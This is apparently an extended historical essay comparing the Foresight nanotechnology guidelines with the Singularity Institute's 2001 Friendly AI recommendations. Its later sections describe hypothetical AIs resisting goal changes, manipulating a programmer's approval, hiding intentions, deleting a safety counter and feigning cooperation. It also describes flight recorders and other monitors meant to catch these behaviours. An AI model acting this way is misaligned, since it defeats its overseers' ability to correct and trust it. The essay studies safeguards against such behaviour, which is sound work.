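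Neighbours can see an unmown lawn, whereas in a secret weapons laboratory the only colleagues who could object have already agreed to do the work, and their shared norm may be to keep quiet about it. The drafters suggested in 2000 that moral repugnance had perhaps held back the development and use of biological weapons. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, the sixth version of the Guidelines, wrote that the treaty against those weapons "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". Repugnance may have helped to limit the weapons' use, but it did not stop governments from making them. Reynolds himself thought professional norms were insufficient on their own.

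### The insurance discount

A discount on insurance would give developers a financial reason to comply. An insurer that expects fewer accidents from compliant developers can charge them less. A developer saves money by complying only if the discount exceeds the cost of compliance. In the invented example below, the insurer takes 20 per cent off the premium and compliance costs every developer $60,000 a year.

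| Developer | Annual premium | Discount | Cost of compliance | Net effect of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturer | $500,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | saves $40,000 |
| Start-up company | $100,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | loses $40,000 |
| Laboratory with no insurance | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | loses $60,000 |

With these numbers, compliance saves a developer money only if its premium is above $300,000. The discount therefore works best on large, established companies. It is too small to persuade the start-up, and it gives no incentive to a government laboratory that pays for its own accidents or to a group secretly building a weapon. Compulsory insurance, which Joy had suggested, would bring more developers into the scheme, but only those the authorities could find.

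The worst accidents would barely affect the size of the discount. Suppose an insurance policy pays out at most $10 million, and compliance removes a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that a replicator will do $1 trillion of damage. Removing that risk is worth an average of $100 million a year to society, but it saves the insurer an average of only $1,000 a year, because the insurer would never have paid more than $10 million. A competitive insurer therefore has no reason to offer a discount of more than $1,000 a year for preventing the disaster that most worried the drafters.

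Insurers also set prices from records of past claims, and there were none for replicators. An insurer in 2000 could not have known whether the safeguards would reduce accidents by 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

### Denying technology and markets

Compliant developers would have to act together to deny technology and markets to those who refused the Guidelines. Any compliant developer could profit by selling to a refuser, while bearing only a small part of the resulting danger. Competition law might prohibit a formal agreement not to sell. Withholding intellectual property also depends on the law, since patents are effective only if courts enforce them.

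This incentive is also hard to reconcile with the argument about bans. If a tiny group of evaders can develop MNT alone, it will lose little when suppliers and customers shun it. If the group needs suppliers and customers, a nearly complete ban could stop it too. A plausible answer is that a hostile state can work alone while an ordinary company cannot, but then the incentive would mainly discipline the less dangerous developers.

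When the Foresight Institute released the Guidelines, Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, proposed that agencies funding advanced nanotechnology, including military ones, require a pledge of adherence before paying out any money. The NIH had enforced its recombinant DNA rules in much the same way. A funder can impose such a condition before the work begins, without waiting for insurers to collect data or for competitors to cooperate. But this makes the rule compulsory for anyone who needs the money and leaves everyone else unaffected.

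### Preparing for law, and whether 2000 was too early

The drafters suggested that later, legally binding versions might rely on laboratory certification, random inspections, peer pressure and stiff penalties. They expected imperfect enforcement but thought unpredictable inspections, followed by swift and predictable punishment, might deter people better than the alternatives. On this view, developers would try the rules first and legislators would then keep what worked, but nobody had a replicator to try them on.

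Lewis (2009), whose firm maintained Foresight's website, also made this objection. Unlike recombinant DNA in 1975, self-replicating nanotechnology was still a "visionary proposal" that most scientists doubted. He wrote that none of the basic research needed over the next decade or so was held up by a lack of rules on how to stop replicators escaping.

Lewis also thought that the early rules had drawn attention to the wrong problem. He quoted Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, who complained in 2006 that nearly half of the guidelines dealt with self-replication even though they treated it as unnecessary and unlikely. Rothblatt preferred a treaty that would give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce self-replicators. Lewis pointed to other consequences of advanced nanotechnology, such as governments using new means of surveillance to suppress dissent, and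 machines leaving most people unable to earn a living. Lewis argued that Asilomar offered no guidance on such questions because the scientists there had kept to laboratory safety.

Starting early has some advantages. Reynolds thought that careful discussion becomes harder as a technology approaches feasibility and tempers rise. People can also settle broad questions of design before they build anything, such as whether a factory needs machines that copy themselves. But no one can tell whether detailed rules are any good without testing them on working machines. In 2000 the Foresight Institute said the full development of nanotechnology was decades away, so by its own estimate such testing would not begin for a long time.

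### What became of the Guidelines

Apart from Zyvex's early endorsement, there is little sign that the Guidelines won over the organisations they were meant for. Jacobstein's 2006 history of the document lists many reviewers, conferences and appearances before congressional committees, but no company or funder that adopted the rules. Although the drafters had offered industry a way to avoid bad regulation, Jacobstein admitted that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

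Jacobstein rewrote the rules for version 4, which the Foresight Institute released in October 2004, as three scorecards for professionals, industry and government. Users gave themselves zero to five points for each rule. He had noticed companies using similar self-assessments to control quality. The format made compliance easier to discuss, but the totals could mislead. A developer who built unapproved replicators, and scored zero on the two professional rules against them, could still get 30 points out of 40.

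Version 4 changed the content of the guidelines more than their format. Following a 2004 paper by Drexler and Phoenix, it called for molecular manufacturing with specialised tools and no self-replicating machines. If anyone did build such machines, they had to be incapable of evolving, whereas the 2000 version had only discouraged evolution. Jacobstein moved the insurance discounts and the denial of markets to the government scorecard, which made governments responsible for the two incentives that had looked most like private substitutes for law. The same scorecard included a new condition that users of advanced nanotechnology accept third-party inspection.

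Version 4 also covered nanoparticles, which are tiny pieces of ordinary substances and cannot copy themselves. Manufacturers were already putting them in sunblocks and coatings, and workers might inhale them. The new rules called for industrial hygiene and for toxicology studies as soon as feasible.

Version 6 (April 2006) went further in this direction. Jacobstein dropped "molecular" from the title and began with the nanoscale materials that companies were already selling. He expected regulators to handle the risks of these materials by extending existing health, workplace and environmental rules. He thought productive nanosystems, his new name for molecular manufacturing machinery, might take over a decade to mature. He narrowed the concern about replication to autonomous replicators, which carry both the machinery and the instructions to copy themselves. That definition excludes machines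 that depend on broadcast instructions, so he could allow for replicating systems in medicine, environmental monitoring and security under several layers of control.

Jacobstein also became more confident about soft law. In 2004 he wrote that it might in some instances be as effective as hard law at preventing unsafe practices. In 2006 he called it "at least as effective", but offered no new case to support the stronger claim. However, he accepted that the public would probably want elected representatives to provide some oversight, and he recommended combining controls by practitioners, industry and government.

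Version 6 was still current when Lewis criticised it in 2009. By then Foresight was also doing slower, more technical work. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, it had taken part since July 2005 in an American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. After three years the international body had still not agreed on a definition of "nanotechnology".

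The replicator rules remain untested because no developer has built a replicator by molecular nanotechnology. No developer has had to choose whether to follow them, and no safeguard has had to stop a replicator from escaping. The absence of accidents is therefore not evidence that the Guidelines work.

### Voluntary reporting of materials already on sale

Policymakers turned their attention to the materials companies were selling. Carbon nanotubes, silver particles and similar products are useful because of properties that come from their small size, but those properties might also make them harmful to inhale or release into rivers. Governments did not know which materials companies were making or how poisonous those materials were. Britain and the United States began by asking companies to volunteer the information.

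These schemes tested something different from the Foresight Guidelines, because governments ran them and mainly asked companies to disclose what they knew, without requiring them to give anything up. But both relied on the expectation that nanotechnology companies would accept some burden for the sake of safety when no law required it.

Defra (2009), the British environment department, said there was very little evidence for judging the risks of these materials or deciding which controls they needed. It sent its plan for a voluntary reporting scheme to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies. The scheme opened in September 2006 and was to run for two years. Lord Rooker, the minister responsible, called it critical that as many companies and organisations as possible take part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting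 scheme*).

Few organisations submitted data to DEFRA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme. Bergeson (2007), in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*, reported nine submissions after about a year, seven from industry and two from universities. A government advisory committee concluded that the department needed to improve its guidance to get more and better data. The total was still nine the following May, according to Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, and it reached eleven by the end of 2008. More than three times as many people and organisations commented on the plan as submitted data, though some commenters may have had no materials to report.

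The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Under the Basic Program, companies would send in what they already knew about their materials, including their properties, hazards and uses, and how they managed risk. Under the In-Depth Program, they would work with the agency to produce new test data. To recruit participants, the EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly, and its staff spoke about the program at over 30 meetings.

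EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) states that 16 companies and trade associations had described 91 materials when the six-month reporting period ended in July 2008. By 8 December, 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. Four companies had agreed to join the In-Depth Program.

EPA staff estimated how much was missing by comparing the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products. They found 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of these, but companies reported commercial production of only 15; the rest were for research. One chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, and when the staff counted each form separately, about 90 per cent of the materials probably on sale were missing.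 The comparison was rough because neither database verified manufacturers' descriptions, and both included some products that were outside the programme's scope or made abroad. Still, these errors would have to be very large for the programme's actual coverage to have been good.

Most submissions described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment, which mattered most. The agency also could not tell whether participants had reported all their materials. It nevertheless called the programme successful so far, because it had learned how companies handled nanomaterials and had found several companies that should have been filing notices required by law. On testing, it wrote that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

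Critics had expected this. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) stressed that the programme had covered less than a tenth of more than 1,000 materials. Denison, a senior scientist at the same organisation, recalled that more than three years earlier a varied group of stakeholders had advised the EPA to prepare mandatory reporting rules as a backstop and to limit the basic stage to six months. The agency instead started the voluntary programme without a backstop, so companies risked very little by not reporting.

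The poor response does not prove that companies would also ignore rules against dangerous replicators. A company might hesitate to report a material because the data could lead to regulation or help a competitor, even if it handled the material carefully. A runaway replicator would also be a far more obvious danger than an untested powder. But most companies did not even send in existing data, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable design.

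The EPA eventually made reporting mandatory. Its proposal (EPA 2015) cited the gaps that the voluntary programme had left in its knowledge of production, uses and exposures. The final rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (EPA 2017), required companies to report once on each distinct form of a material, except for information they had already volunteered. The agency estimated that industry would spend about $27.8 million on compliance in the first year. The rule exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million and did not require new tests. It took effect in August 2017, more than eight years after the interim report.

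For materials that count as new chemicals, the EPA had stronger powers all along, because manufacturers must notify it before they start production. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* reports over 160 such notices for nanoscale materials since 2005. In response, the agency has restricted uses, limited releases into the environment and required protective equipment. It has also ordered the kind of safety tests that only four companies had volunteered to help develop.

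## The Singularity Institute's guidelines of 2001: origin, content and debt to Foresight

In April 2001 the Foresight Guidelines were ten months old, and it was not yet clear that few organisations would adopt them. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) reported for Wired News that Yudkowsky, then a 21-year-old researcher at the Singularity Institute, wanted the institute's AI guidelines eventually to become "the equivalent of the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines".

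### The evidence that Foresight was the model

McCullagh was paraphrasing Yudkowsky, who may have put it differently. Yudkowsky read the article and emailed McCullagh about it the same day. In the excerpts that McCullagh forwarded to a mailing list (Yudkowsky, 2001, *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*), Yudkowsky complained that the article contained too much about his life and nothing specific about his design, but he did not complain about the comparison with Foresight. This is only modest evidence that the paraphrase was accurate, since McCullagh left out parts of the email.

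The SIAI Guidelines were still two months away when the article appeared on 19 April. The day before, the institute had released a draft of the theory behind them and asked for comments. Yudkowsky (2001) recalled in the announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that he had set aside a longer paper the previous September to write a small one about Friendly AI. The small paper took eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest of the longer one.

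Yudkowsky and Jacobstein were also both due to speak at the Foresight gathering in September 2000. Jacobstein's talk on the Foresight Guidelines may have given Yudkowsky the idea of writing his own, but the timing is the only evidence for this. His views were changing. That November he told an online discussion group that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective, in which case a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover it for itself.

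Yudkowsky was also a Senior Associate of Foresight, one of the members for whom the institute held its spring gatherings. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, a notice on Foresight's website, he told readers that he hoped to discuss the draft with them at the gathering that weekend. A special interest group on the Singularity (the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable) met at that spring's gathering, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of Wikipedia's article on the Singularity Institute. The members could therefore have discussed the draft there, though neither source records that they did.

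The Singularity Institute released CFAI 1.0 and the SIAI Guidelines together on 15 June 2001. CFAI opens with an endorsement from Drexler, then Foresight's chairman, who credited the institute with starting to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in people's idea of the future. The endorsement is for the theory and does not mention either set of guidelines. Foresight's other founder, Christine Peterson, joined the institute's advisory board in October 2004, too late to have influenced the 2001 text.

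Yudkowsky thus knew Foresight first-hand and wanted his rules to gain the standing he expected Foresight's to have. This evidence does not show that he copied any particular rule. The reference list in MIRI's later edition of CFAI includes two of Drexler's books, Joy's essay and Freitas's paper on global ecophagy, but not the Foresight Guidelines.

The SIAI Guidelines could gain such standing only if AI researchers took them seriously, and McCullagh found little interest. One well-known researcher called the draft "Worthless speculation" and asked to hear back when there was running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that making a system friendly would be relatively easy compared with making it reasonably intelligent. Yudkowsky replied in his email that the institute had no money to write code and was doing what it could in the meantime. Foresight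 had at least been able to announce the support of Zyvex, whereas Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, praised CFAI without committing his company to anything.

### What the recommendations covered

The following account of the recommendations is second-hand. It relies on CFAI and on *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard (2003) cites four design recommendations by number and identifies terms he considered too vague. The third concerned "changes to supergoal content", the fourth used the words "valid" and "good", the fifth dealt with causal validity semantics and the programmers' intentions, and the seventh used the word "mistaken". These terms correspond to features that CFAI explains at length.

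The recommendations were for AI projects in general, including those of companies with no plans to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky did not think any commercial system of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but he wanted companies to build in "forward compatibility" by designing current systems so that later programmers could add stronger safeguards without starting again. For example, a programmer can split a system whose goals all depend on one central goal into independent drives, but uniting independent drives under one goal would be much harder.

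A company that seriously expected its AI to exceed human intelligence should install each structural feature one stage before it became necessary, and supply the 10 per cent of moral knowledge that would provide 90 per cent of the benefit. Yudkowsky accepted that companies had limited time and that customers would not want an overcautious tool, such as a data-mining program that argues with the chief executive against layoffs because they might be unFriendly. The Singularity Institute, which intended to build a seed AI, set itself a stricter standard. It would aim to work two or more stages ahead and to include as much Friendliness as the AI could represent.

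### One supergoal

A supergoal is something an AI values for its own sake, while a subgoal is something it values only because it expects the subgoal to lead to a supergoal. For someone who wants a wet sponge, putting a dry sponge in water is a subgoal. If the sponge turns out to be wet already, there is no reason to put it in water.

Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be an AI's only supergoal, with every other goal derived from it. Suppose the programmers want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself instead of helping the people nearby. They could make self-improvement a second supergoal and give it more weight, but the AI would then keep improving itself even when this harmed people. Yudkowsky told programmers to examine their own reasons instead. They want the AI to improve because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, so the AI should want to improve for the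 same reason. If it learned that an improvement would make it dangerous, it would no longer want that improvement.

Under this design, the AI has no motivation to pursue a goal that does not serve Friendliness, so Friendliness never has to overrule a competing goal. But a mistake in the supergoal affects everything the AI does. Yudkowsky expected programmers to make such mistakes, and most of the other features are ways to recover from them.

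### A supergoal that programmers can correct

The Singularity Institute's short introduction explained that an AI whose fixed supergoal is to paint cars green will resist having that goal changed to red. In CFAI, Yudkowsky proposed a remedy he called external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, much as a witness's description refers to a real suspect. The description can be wrong, and correcting it helps the police find the person they were already looking for.

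The AI treats the programmers' statements as evidence. Yudkowsky showed how strong such evidence could be by imagining an AI that initially sees a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. Of the 100,000 possible worlds it considers, curiosity leads to discoveries in 10,000, and in 9,000 of those the programmers say so. In the other 90,000 it does not, but in nine the programmers mistakenly say that it does. Once the AI hears the statement, it must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the statement is true in 9,000 of them, so its confidence rises to 99.9 per cent.

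The result depends mostly on how rarely the AI expects its programmers to be wrong. If it expected the mistaken statement in 900 worlds instead of nine, its confidence would rise only to about 91 per cent. The programmers also supply the AI's initial estimate of their own reliability. Yudkowsky acknowledged the circularity but noted that the AI could test the estimate, for instance by checking their statements against later experience. However, an AI that began by believing that programmers' statements were worthless might ignore any number of reassurances.

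Probabilities alone would not make a goal correctable in the right way. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of them. An AI with fixed goals ignores his protests. The programmer then tries a patch, and the AI concludes that its real supergoal is to make him satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain to be satisfied with anything. It has mistaken his satisfaction, which was supposed to indicate that it was doing well, for the goal itself.

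### Causal validity semantics

The AI in the brain-rewiring scenario does not understand why the programmer's approval matters. His approval is useful evidence because he normally reaches it by thinking sensibly about what is good. Approval produced by rewiring does not come from such thinking, so it is not evidence of what is good. Under causal validity semantics, the AI would look at how its goals and design came about and trust them only as far as the process that produced them deserves trust. According to Hibbard, the fifth recommendation required "that the AI model the causal process that led to the AI's creation".

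Causal validity semantics would also deal with mistakes in the AI's code. External reference semantics let an AI change its beliefs about Friendliness, but do not give it a way to use a programmer's comment to repair the machinery that handles those beliefs. Suppose the programmers of a traffic-control AI intend to give everyone's safety equal weight, but one of them misplaces a decimal point and the residents of one district count for a tenth as much as other people. An AI that took its code as the definition of Friendliness would preserve the error. An AI with causal validity semantics would see that the number came from a typing mistake and could ask for a correction.

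Yudkowsky proposed to teach this gradually. A programmer would begin by correcting spelling mistakes, to show the AI that a later statement often replaces an earlier one because the earlier one was a slip. The programmer would then correct decisions based on false beliefs about the world. Eventually the AI would discuss philosophy with its programmers and make tentative guesses about how they reasoned.

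A companion feature, shaper/anchor semantics, concerned the sources of the programmers' moral views. In CFAI a "shaper" is one of the causes of a moral view, such as a belief that people are morally equal. According to Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a later summary of the book, an AI that learned these causes could predict the programmers' answers to new questions and correct their mistakes. For example, if they told it not to cheat Alice and not to cheat Bob, it could infer a principle that also protected Carol. If a programmer later made an exception for Carol without giving a reason, the AI could ask whether this was an oversight. "Anchors" would help the AI absorb moral ideas that even the programmers had not worked out. The fourth recommendation probably covered this feature, since it used the words "valid" and "good". Hibbard objected that nobody had defined these words rigorously.

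### Injunctions

An AI with all these features could still do great damage before anyone corrected it. In a later version of the scenario about loving parents, the AI has causal validity semantics and readily accepts the programmer's correction, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking.

Yudkowsky proposed injunctions partly to prevent such haste. An injunction is a rule that an AI follows for general reasons, without working out the consequences each time. People do something similar when they always leave early for the airport. They usually waste half an hour, but missing a flight would be much worse. In the last version of the scenario, the AI has learned that an unnecessary ten-second delay is far less harmful than accidentally destroying the Midwest, so it asks the programmer whether he really meant the whole universe, and he says no.

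Ethical injunctions are stricter and allow no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break them by mistake than for a good reason. Yudkowsky's example is a rule against hiding actions or thoughts from the programmers. To use invented numbers, if a young AI would decide to hide something 100 times, and a fault in its goals would cause 95 of those decisions, an absolute rule would block 95 bad decisions and five good ones. If the AI expected its programmers to panic and rewrite it after discovering a certain thought, their panic would probably be justified.

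It is hard to decide when such a rule should end. Yudkowsky could imagine wanting an AI much more intelligent than humans to conceal something from him. But a young AI that decides it is intelligent enough to ignore the rule has probably malfunctioned, just as people who think they are too virtuous for power to corrupt are often wrong. He suggested letting the rule lapse once the AI was well above human intelligence. He thought this would probably be safe because an AI, unlike a human, would have no built-in tendency to overrate itself, even if the rule became inconvenient.

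That answer depends on how people build the AI. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would have few human tendencies unless its programmers put them there. An AI that learned by imitating human writing might also acquire human overconfidence, and a rule letting it judge its own maturity would then be much less safe.

### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky proposed a flight recorder so that the moment when an AI decides to hide its intentions could be inspected later. If an AI's goals go wrong and it is clever enough to hide this, it may appear normal from then on unless someone notices that moment.

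The recorder could store the AI's inputs instead of its every thought, because a fully deterministic computer always does the same thing when it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same times. A project could record every input, including changes to the AI's code, with the exact clock tick at which it arrived. Anyone with the record could later rerun the AI and stop it at any instant. The replay would confirm that nothing outside the record had affected the AI, and investigators could search for the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions" for as long as they liked. To escape discovery, the AI would have to fool both the tools available at the time and any invented later.

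For example, a project that saved a complete copy of the AI every Monday at noon could reconstruct its state on Wednesday at noon by repeating two days of computation. Checking its whole history would take as much computation as the AI had used so far. Storage and hardware would also be expensive. The storage would have to be impossible to alter, and programmers would have to write the tools for inspecting the AI without its help. Yudkowsky expected that only very large, well-funded projects could afford this, and he did not expect the Singularity Institute to be one of them at first.

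He also described a cheaper version, in which a separate part of the system would continually write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to a tamper-proof record. This would work only if the intention to hide appeared in the summary in a recognisable form before the AI carried it out. He thought even the full recorder would do more to relieve anxiety than to reduce risk, but that the reduction in risk was worth the effort for a project with enough money. It is unclear from Hibbard's critique whether the SIAI Guidelines formally recommended the recorder.

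### The controlled ascent

A controlled ascent is a pause in an AI's self-improvement that gives its programmers time to catch up. Yudkowsky wanted at least a simple version in every program that repeatedly improves itself, even if nobody meant it to become generally intelligent. He had in mind programs like Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built to discover new rules of thumb, including better ways to discover rules. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered that Eurisko might undergo a hard takeoff. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists took seriously a tiny chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and eventually published calculations showing that it could not happen. The comparison supports his case for caution, but physicists could calculate how a nuclear reaction spreads, whereas nobody had a comparable theory of how intelligence grows.

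His simple version is a counter that goes up by one each time the program creates a useful rule or improves a setting. The programmers regularly check the program and confirm that all is well, which resets the count. If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the thresholds might be as follows.

| Improvements since the last check | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Send the programmers an early warning |
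| 50,000 | Stop pursuing self-improvement and call the programmers |
| 51,000 | Save everything and shut down |
| 51,050 | Shut down by a separate emergency mechanism, if the previous step failed |

At the normal rate, a two-week holiday would produce 14,000 improvements, enough for a warning but not a halt. If the program suddenly made 50,000 improvements overnight, it would stop before morning. The counter has to check the total after each improvement because a fast machine could make many improvements in an hour. The counter would also be useful without a takeoff, since programmers don't want to return in the morning to a program they no longer recognise.

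A counter measures the number of improvements but not their importance, so it could miss a takeoff of a few very large ones. A program that rewrites its own code might also delete the counter as a bug. Yudkowsky called it a makeshift safeguard and claimed that it would provide 90 per cent of the benefit for 10 per cent of the work.

A more mature AI would notice that something had stopped it and might object, so it would need a reason to cooperate. The programmers would tell it that too much self-improvement without outside guidance may make it unFriendly. Self-improvement is desirable only as a means to Friendliness, so after 50,000 unchecked improvements another would be slightly undesirable, and the AI would stop because of its own goals. This would no longer work once the AI understood its programmers well enough to predict everything they might say, because it would learn nothing from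 their actual words. By then it would have to be able to correct itself.

### When each feature would become necessary

Yudkowsky tied the features to what an AI could do, so a project could not settle the timetable by the calendar.

| Stage the AI has reached | What it needs by then |
|---|---|
| It can improve itself repeatedly, however primitive it is | An improvements counter |
| It can read its own source code | A flight recorder, if the project can afford one |
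| It can resist changes to its supergoals, or see a reason to do so | External reference semantics |
| It can conceive of being mistaken but cannot reliably foresee the results of its actions | Ethical injunctions |
| It can understand the origins of its own code and doubt its basic philosophy | Causal validity semantics |
| It has any real general intelligence | Well-understood shapers, full external reference semantics and tested causal validity semantics |
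| It has even a remote chance of a hard takeoff | The ability to keep discovering what Friendliness requires and to improve its own architecture |

He thought programmers could immediately add external reference semantics to any existing AI that represented its goals explicitly. Causal validity semantics had to wait until the AI could represent facts about its own code.

The order in the table is not guaranteed. According to Yudkowsky, the start of a hard takeoff would depend on the available computing power and on how well the AI could rewrite its code, neither of which depends on how much Friendliness the programmers have added. The longer AI took to arrive, the more powerful computers would be, and the less intelligent an AI would need to be for a takeoff to begin. A company that was one stage ahead, as it should be, could therefore fall several stages behind overnight. Yudkowsky admitted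 that such a company would have a lot of work to do and might not be able to make the AI wait long enough.

### Foresight's provisions and the Singularity Institute's

The next table compares version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines with the SIAI recommendations and the CFAI features behind them.

| Foresight Guidelines | Singularity Institute | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules, with revisions to follow | Voluntary recommendations, with a request for comments | Close match |
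| Audit trails | Flight recorder | Close match |
| Termination dates and other built-in limits | Controlled ascent | Partial match |
| Evolution "discouraged" | A warning in CFAI that evolution is not safe | Partial match |
| Any copying error should ruin the blueprint | The AI should find and repair errors in its design | Opposite approach |
| No replication in a natural environment | None known; designers should assume that nobody can confine the AI | No counterpart |
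| Access only for responsible actors who accept the rules | None known | No counterpart |
| Insurance discounts | None known | No counterpart |
| Disadvantages in markets, technology and intellectual property for those who refuse | None known | No counterpart |
| Legal liability and criminal prosecution | None known | No counterpart |
| None | A single supergoal that programmers can correct | New |
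| None | Causal validity and shaper/anchor semantics | New |
| None | Ethical injunctions | New |
| None | Safeguards tied to stages of ability | New |

Even the close technical match may owe nothing to Foresight. An audit trail would help an investigator trace where a replicator came from, while a flight recorder would show what an AI had been thinking. Yudkowsky described regular backups and records of code changes as common sense for any complex programming project, so he had no need to learn them from nanotechnologists. But McCullagh's report is evidence that he followed Foresight's example in publishing voluntary rules for a technology that nobody had yet built.

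The two sets of guidelines differ most in how they treat errors. Foresight's drafters wanted to keep a replicator's design fixed, so they asked that an altered copy not work. Yudkowsky could not ask for the same, because a seed AI exists to alter its own design. He tried instead to make its purpose survive the alterations, including any that corrected his own mistakes. He also kept revising the theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) updated the part that described what Friendliness was, in the same year that Jacobstein rewrote the Foresight Guidelines.

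Insurance discounts, market access and legal liability were Foresight's means of influencing developers who might not follow the rules out of conviction. The Singularity Institute had little of this kind to offer or withhold, because it had no code to license and played no part in supplying AI companies with hardware or customers. Liability would also have done little to prevent the worst outcome, as Forrest had already argued about replicators. Yudkowsky thought an unFriendly AI loose on the internet would be a total loss for humanity, which would leave nobody to sue. CFAI does recommend "selective support" for some AI projects over others, as part of a policy that preferred informal pressure to law.

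The institute planned to offer free advice. It hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist", who would help other projects with their safeguards and keep out of the institute's own development work, so that companies could safely share their secrets. If a company was in the middle of a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Evangelist, who was to tell nobody else, including him. Merkle, by contrast, had argued that nanotechnology would be safest under public oversight. In 2001 the institute had not yet found the money for an Evangelist. Its only expert was Yudkowsky, who could not sign a confidentiality agreement because he expected to lead the institute's own AI project.

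## Why the Singularity Institute preferred informal pressure to law

The Foresight drafters expected their rules to become the basis of a law one day, but Yudkowsky did not want Congress to enact his. He explained why in the policy chapter of CFAI, where he weighed regulation, relinquishment and a third option he called selective support.

He began from the view that humanity could no longer avoid every existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of lasting and drastic damage to its future. He warned that people who find all such risks equally unacceptable may choose a policy because it seems to offer a chance of avoiding them all. In his example, one policy has a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent existential risk and an alleged 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk. Another is certain to carry a 20 per cent risk. Frightened people may prefer the first policy, even though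 its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, more than four times the second's.

He also wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. A Friendly AI could work on defences against replicators and refuse to design weapons, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. He therefore thought slowing AI had a drawback that slowing other technologies did not. This argument holds only if the first AI is Friendly, so his choice of policy depended on what would make that most likely.

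### Who would write the rules

Yudkowsky thought the difficulty of building an AI was a natural safeguard, because only exceptionally able researchers would manage it, and they were also the people most likely to solve the problems of Friendliness. He judged that, with the computers of 2001, AI required more genius than Friendliness did. Regulation would shift decisions from these researchers to a committee. He saw no reason to expect that convening a committee of distinguished scientists would solve Friendliness when it would not solve AI.

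The weak point in this premise is the link between the two abilities, since a researcher can be brilliant at making programs learn and have little interest in what goals they learn. Yudkowsky also conceded that a review board could do some good without understanding Friendliness better than the average researcher. It only had to be more competent than the worst of the leading projects, and to help that project more than it confused the others. If there were three leading projects, the board might well be less competent than all of them, but with fifty, at least one would probably be less competent than the board.

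His second premise was that a committee would enforce the rules that seemed most plausible to it, and that these would be the wrong ones. He complained that almost everyone who discussed the subject assumed that an AI would want to dominate people and that designers had to restrain it, a view he called the adversarial attitude. Its best-known product was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm or disobey people. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature asked for something "unbreakable", "absolute" or the like.

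People who think this way would see the main features of Yudkowsky's design as loopholes. A legislator who feared a rebellion, for example, might take an AI's correctable goals as permission to disobey and require fixed ones instead. Yudkowsky predicted that one such forced feature would lead to others. If the rest of the design treated the feature as an error, the programmers would have to add inhibitions to protect it, then more to protect those, until every new ability of the AI threatened the inhibitions.

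Yudkowsky based this premise on his own experience of arguing with people. He allowed that CFAI might clear up the misunderstandings, though he would have been very surprised if it did. He had another reason for keeping legislators away, which applied even if they were not foolish. He expected to improve his theory, and a law that adopted any one theory would replace scientific argument with political influence. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), some critics have since raised an objection that he did not make, warning that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

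Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against laws that prescribe the design of an AI's mind. A law could instead require a developer to keep records, contain its experiments or pay for the damage it causes, and a committee could write such rules without a theory of Friendliness.

### Checking a blueprint and checking a will

For the third premise, Yudkowsky returned to the Foresight Guidelines. He quoted word for word their rule on encrypting a replicator's blueprint, to contrast it with rules for AI. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a replicator complies. Yudkowsky wrote that checking whether an AI project used external reference semantics or causal validity semantics would be harder but still possible. He saw no way to check whether the project had maintained "unity of will".

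He used "unity of will" to mean the ability of an AI and its programmers to cooperate because their aims and decisions are close enough now and will converge later. Suppose the programmers want to pause an AI that would rather continue. If they share the same goals and differ only slightly in what they know, the AI should see that cooperating is worth more than winning the argument. An inspector who saw the AI pause could not tell whether it agreed with the programmers or was only waiting for them to leave. Unity of will is also a relationship between people and a machine, so it does not appear in any one part of the code.

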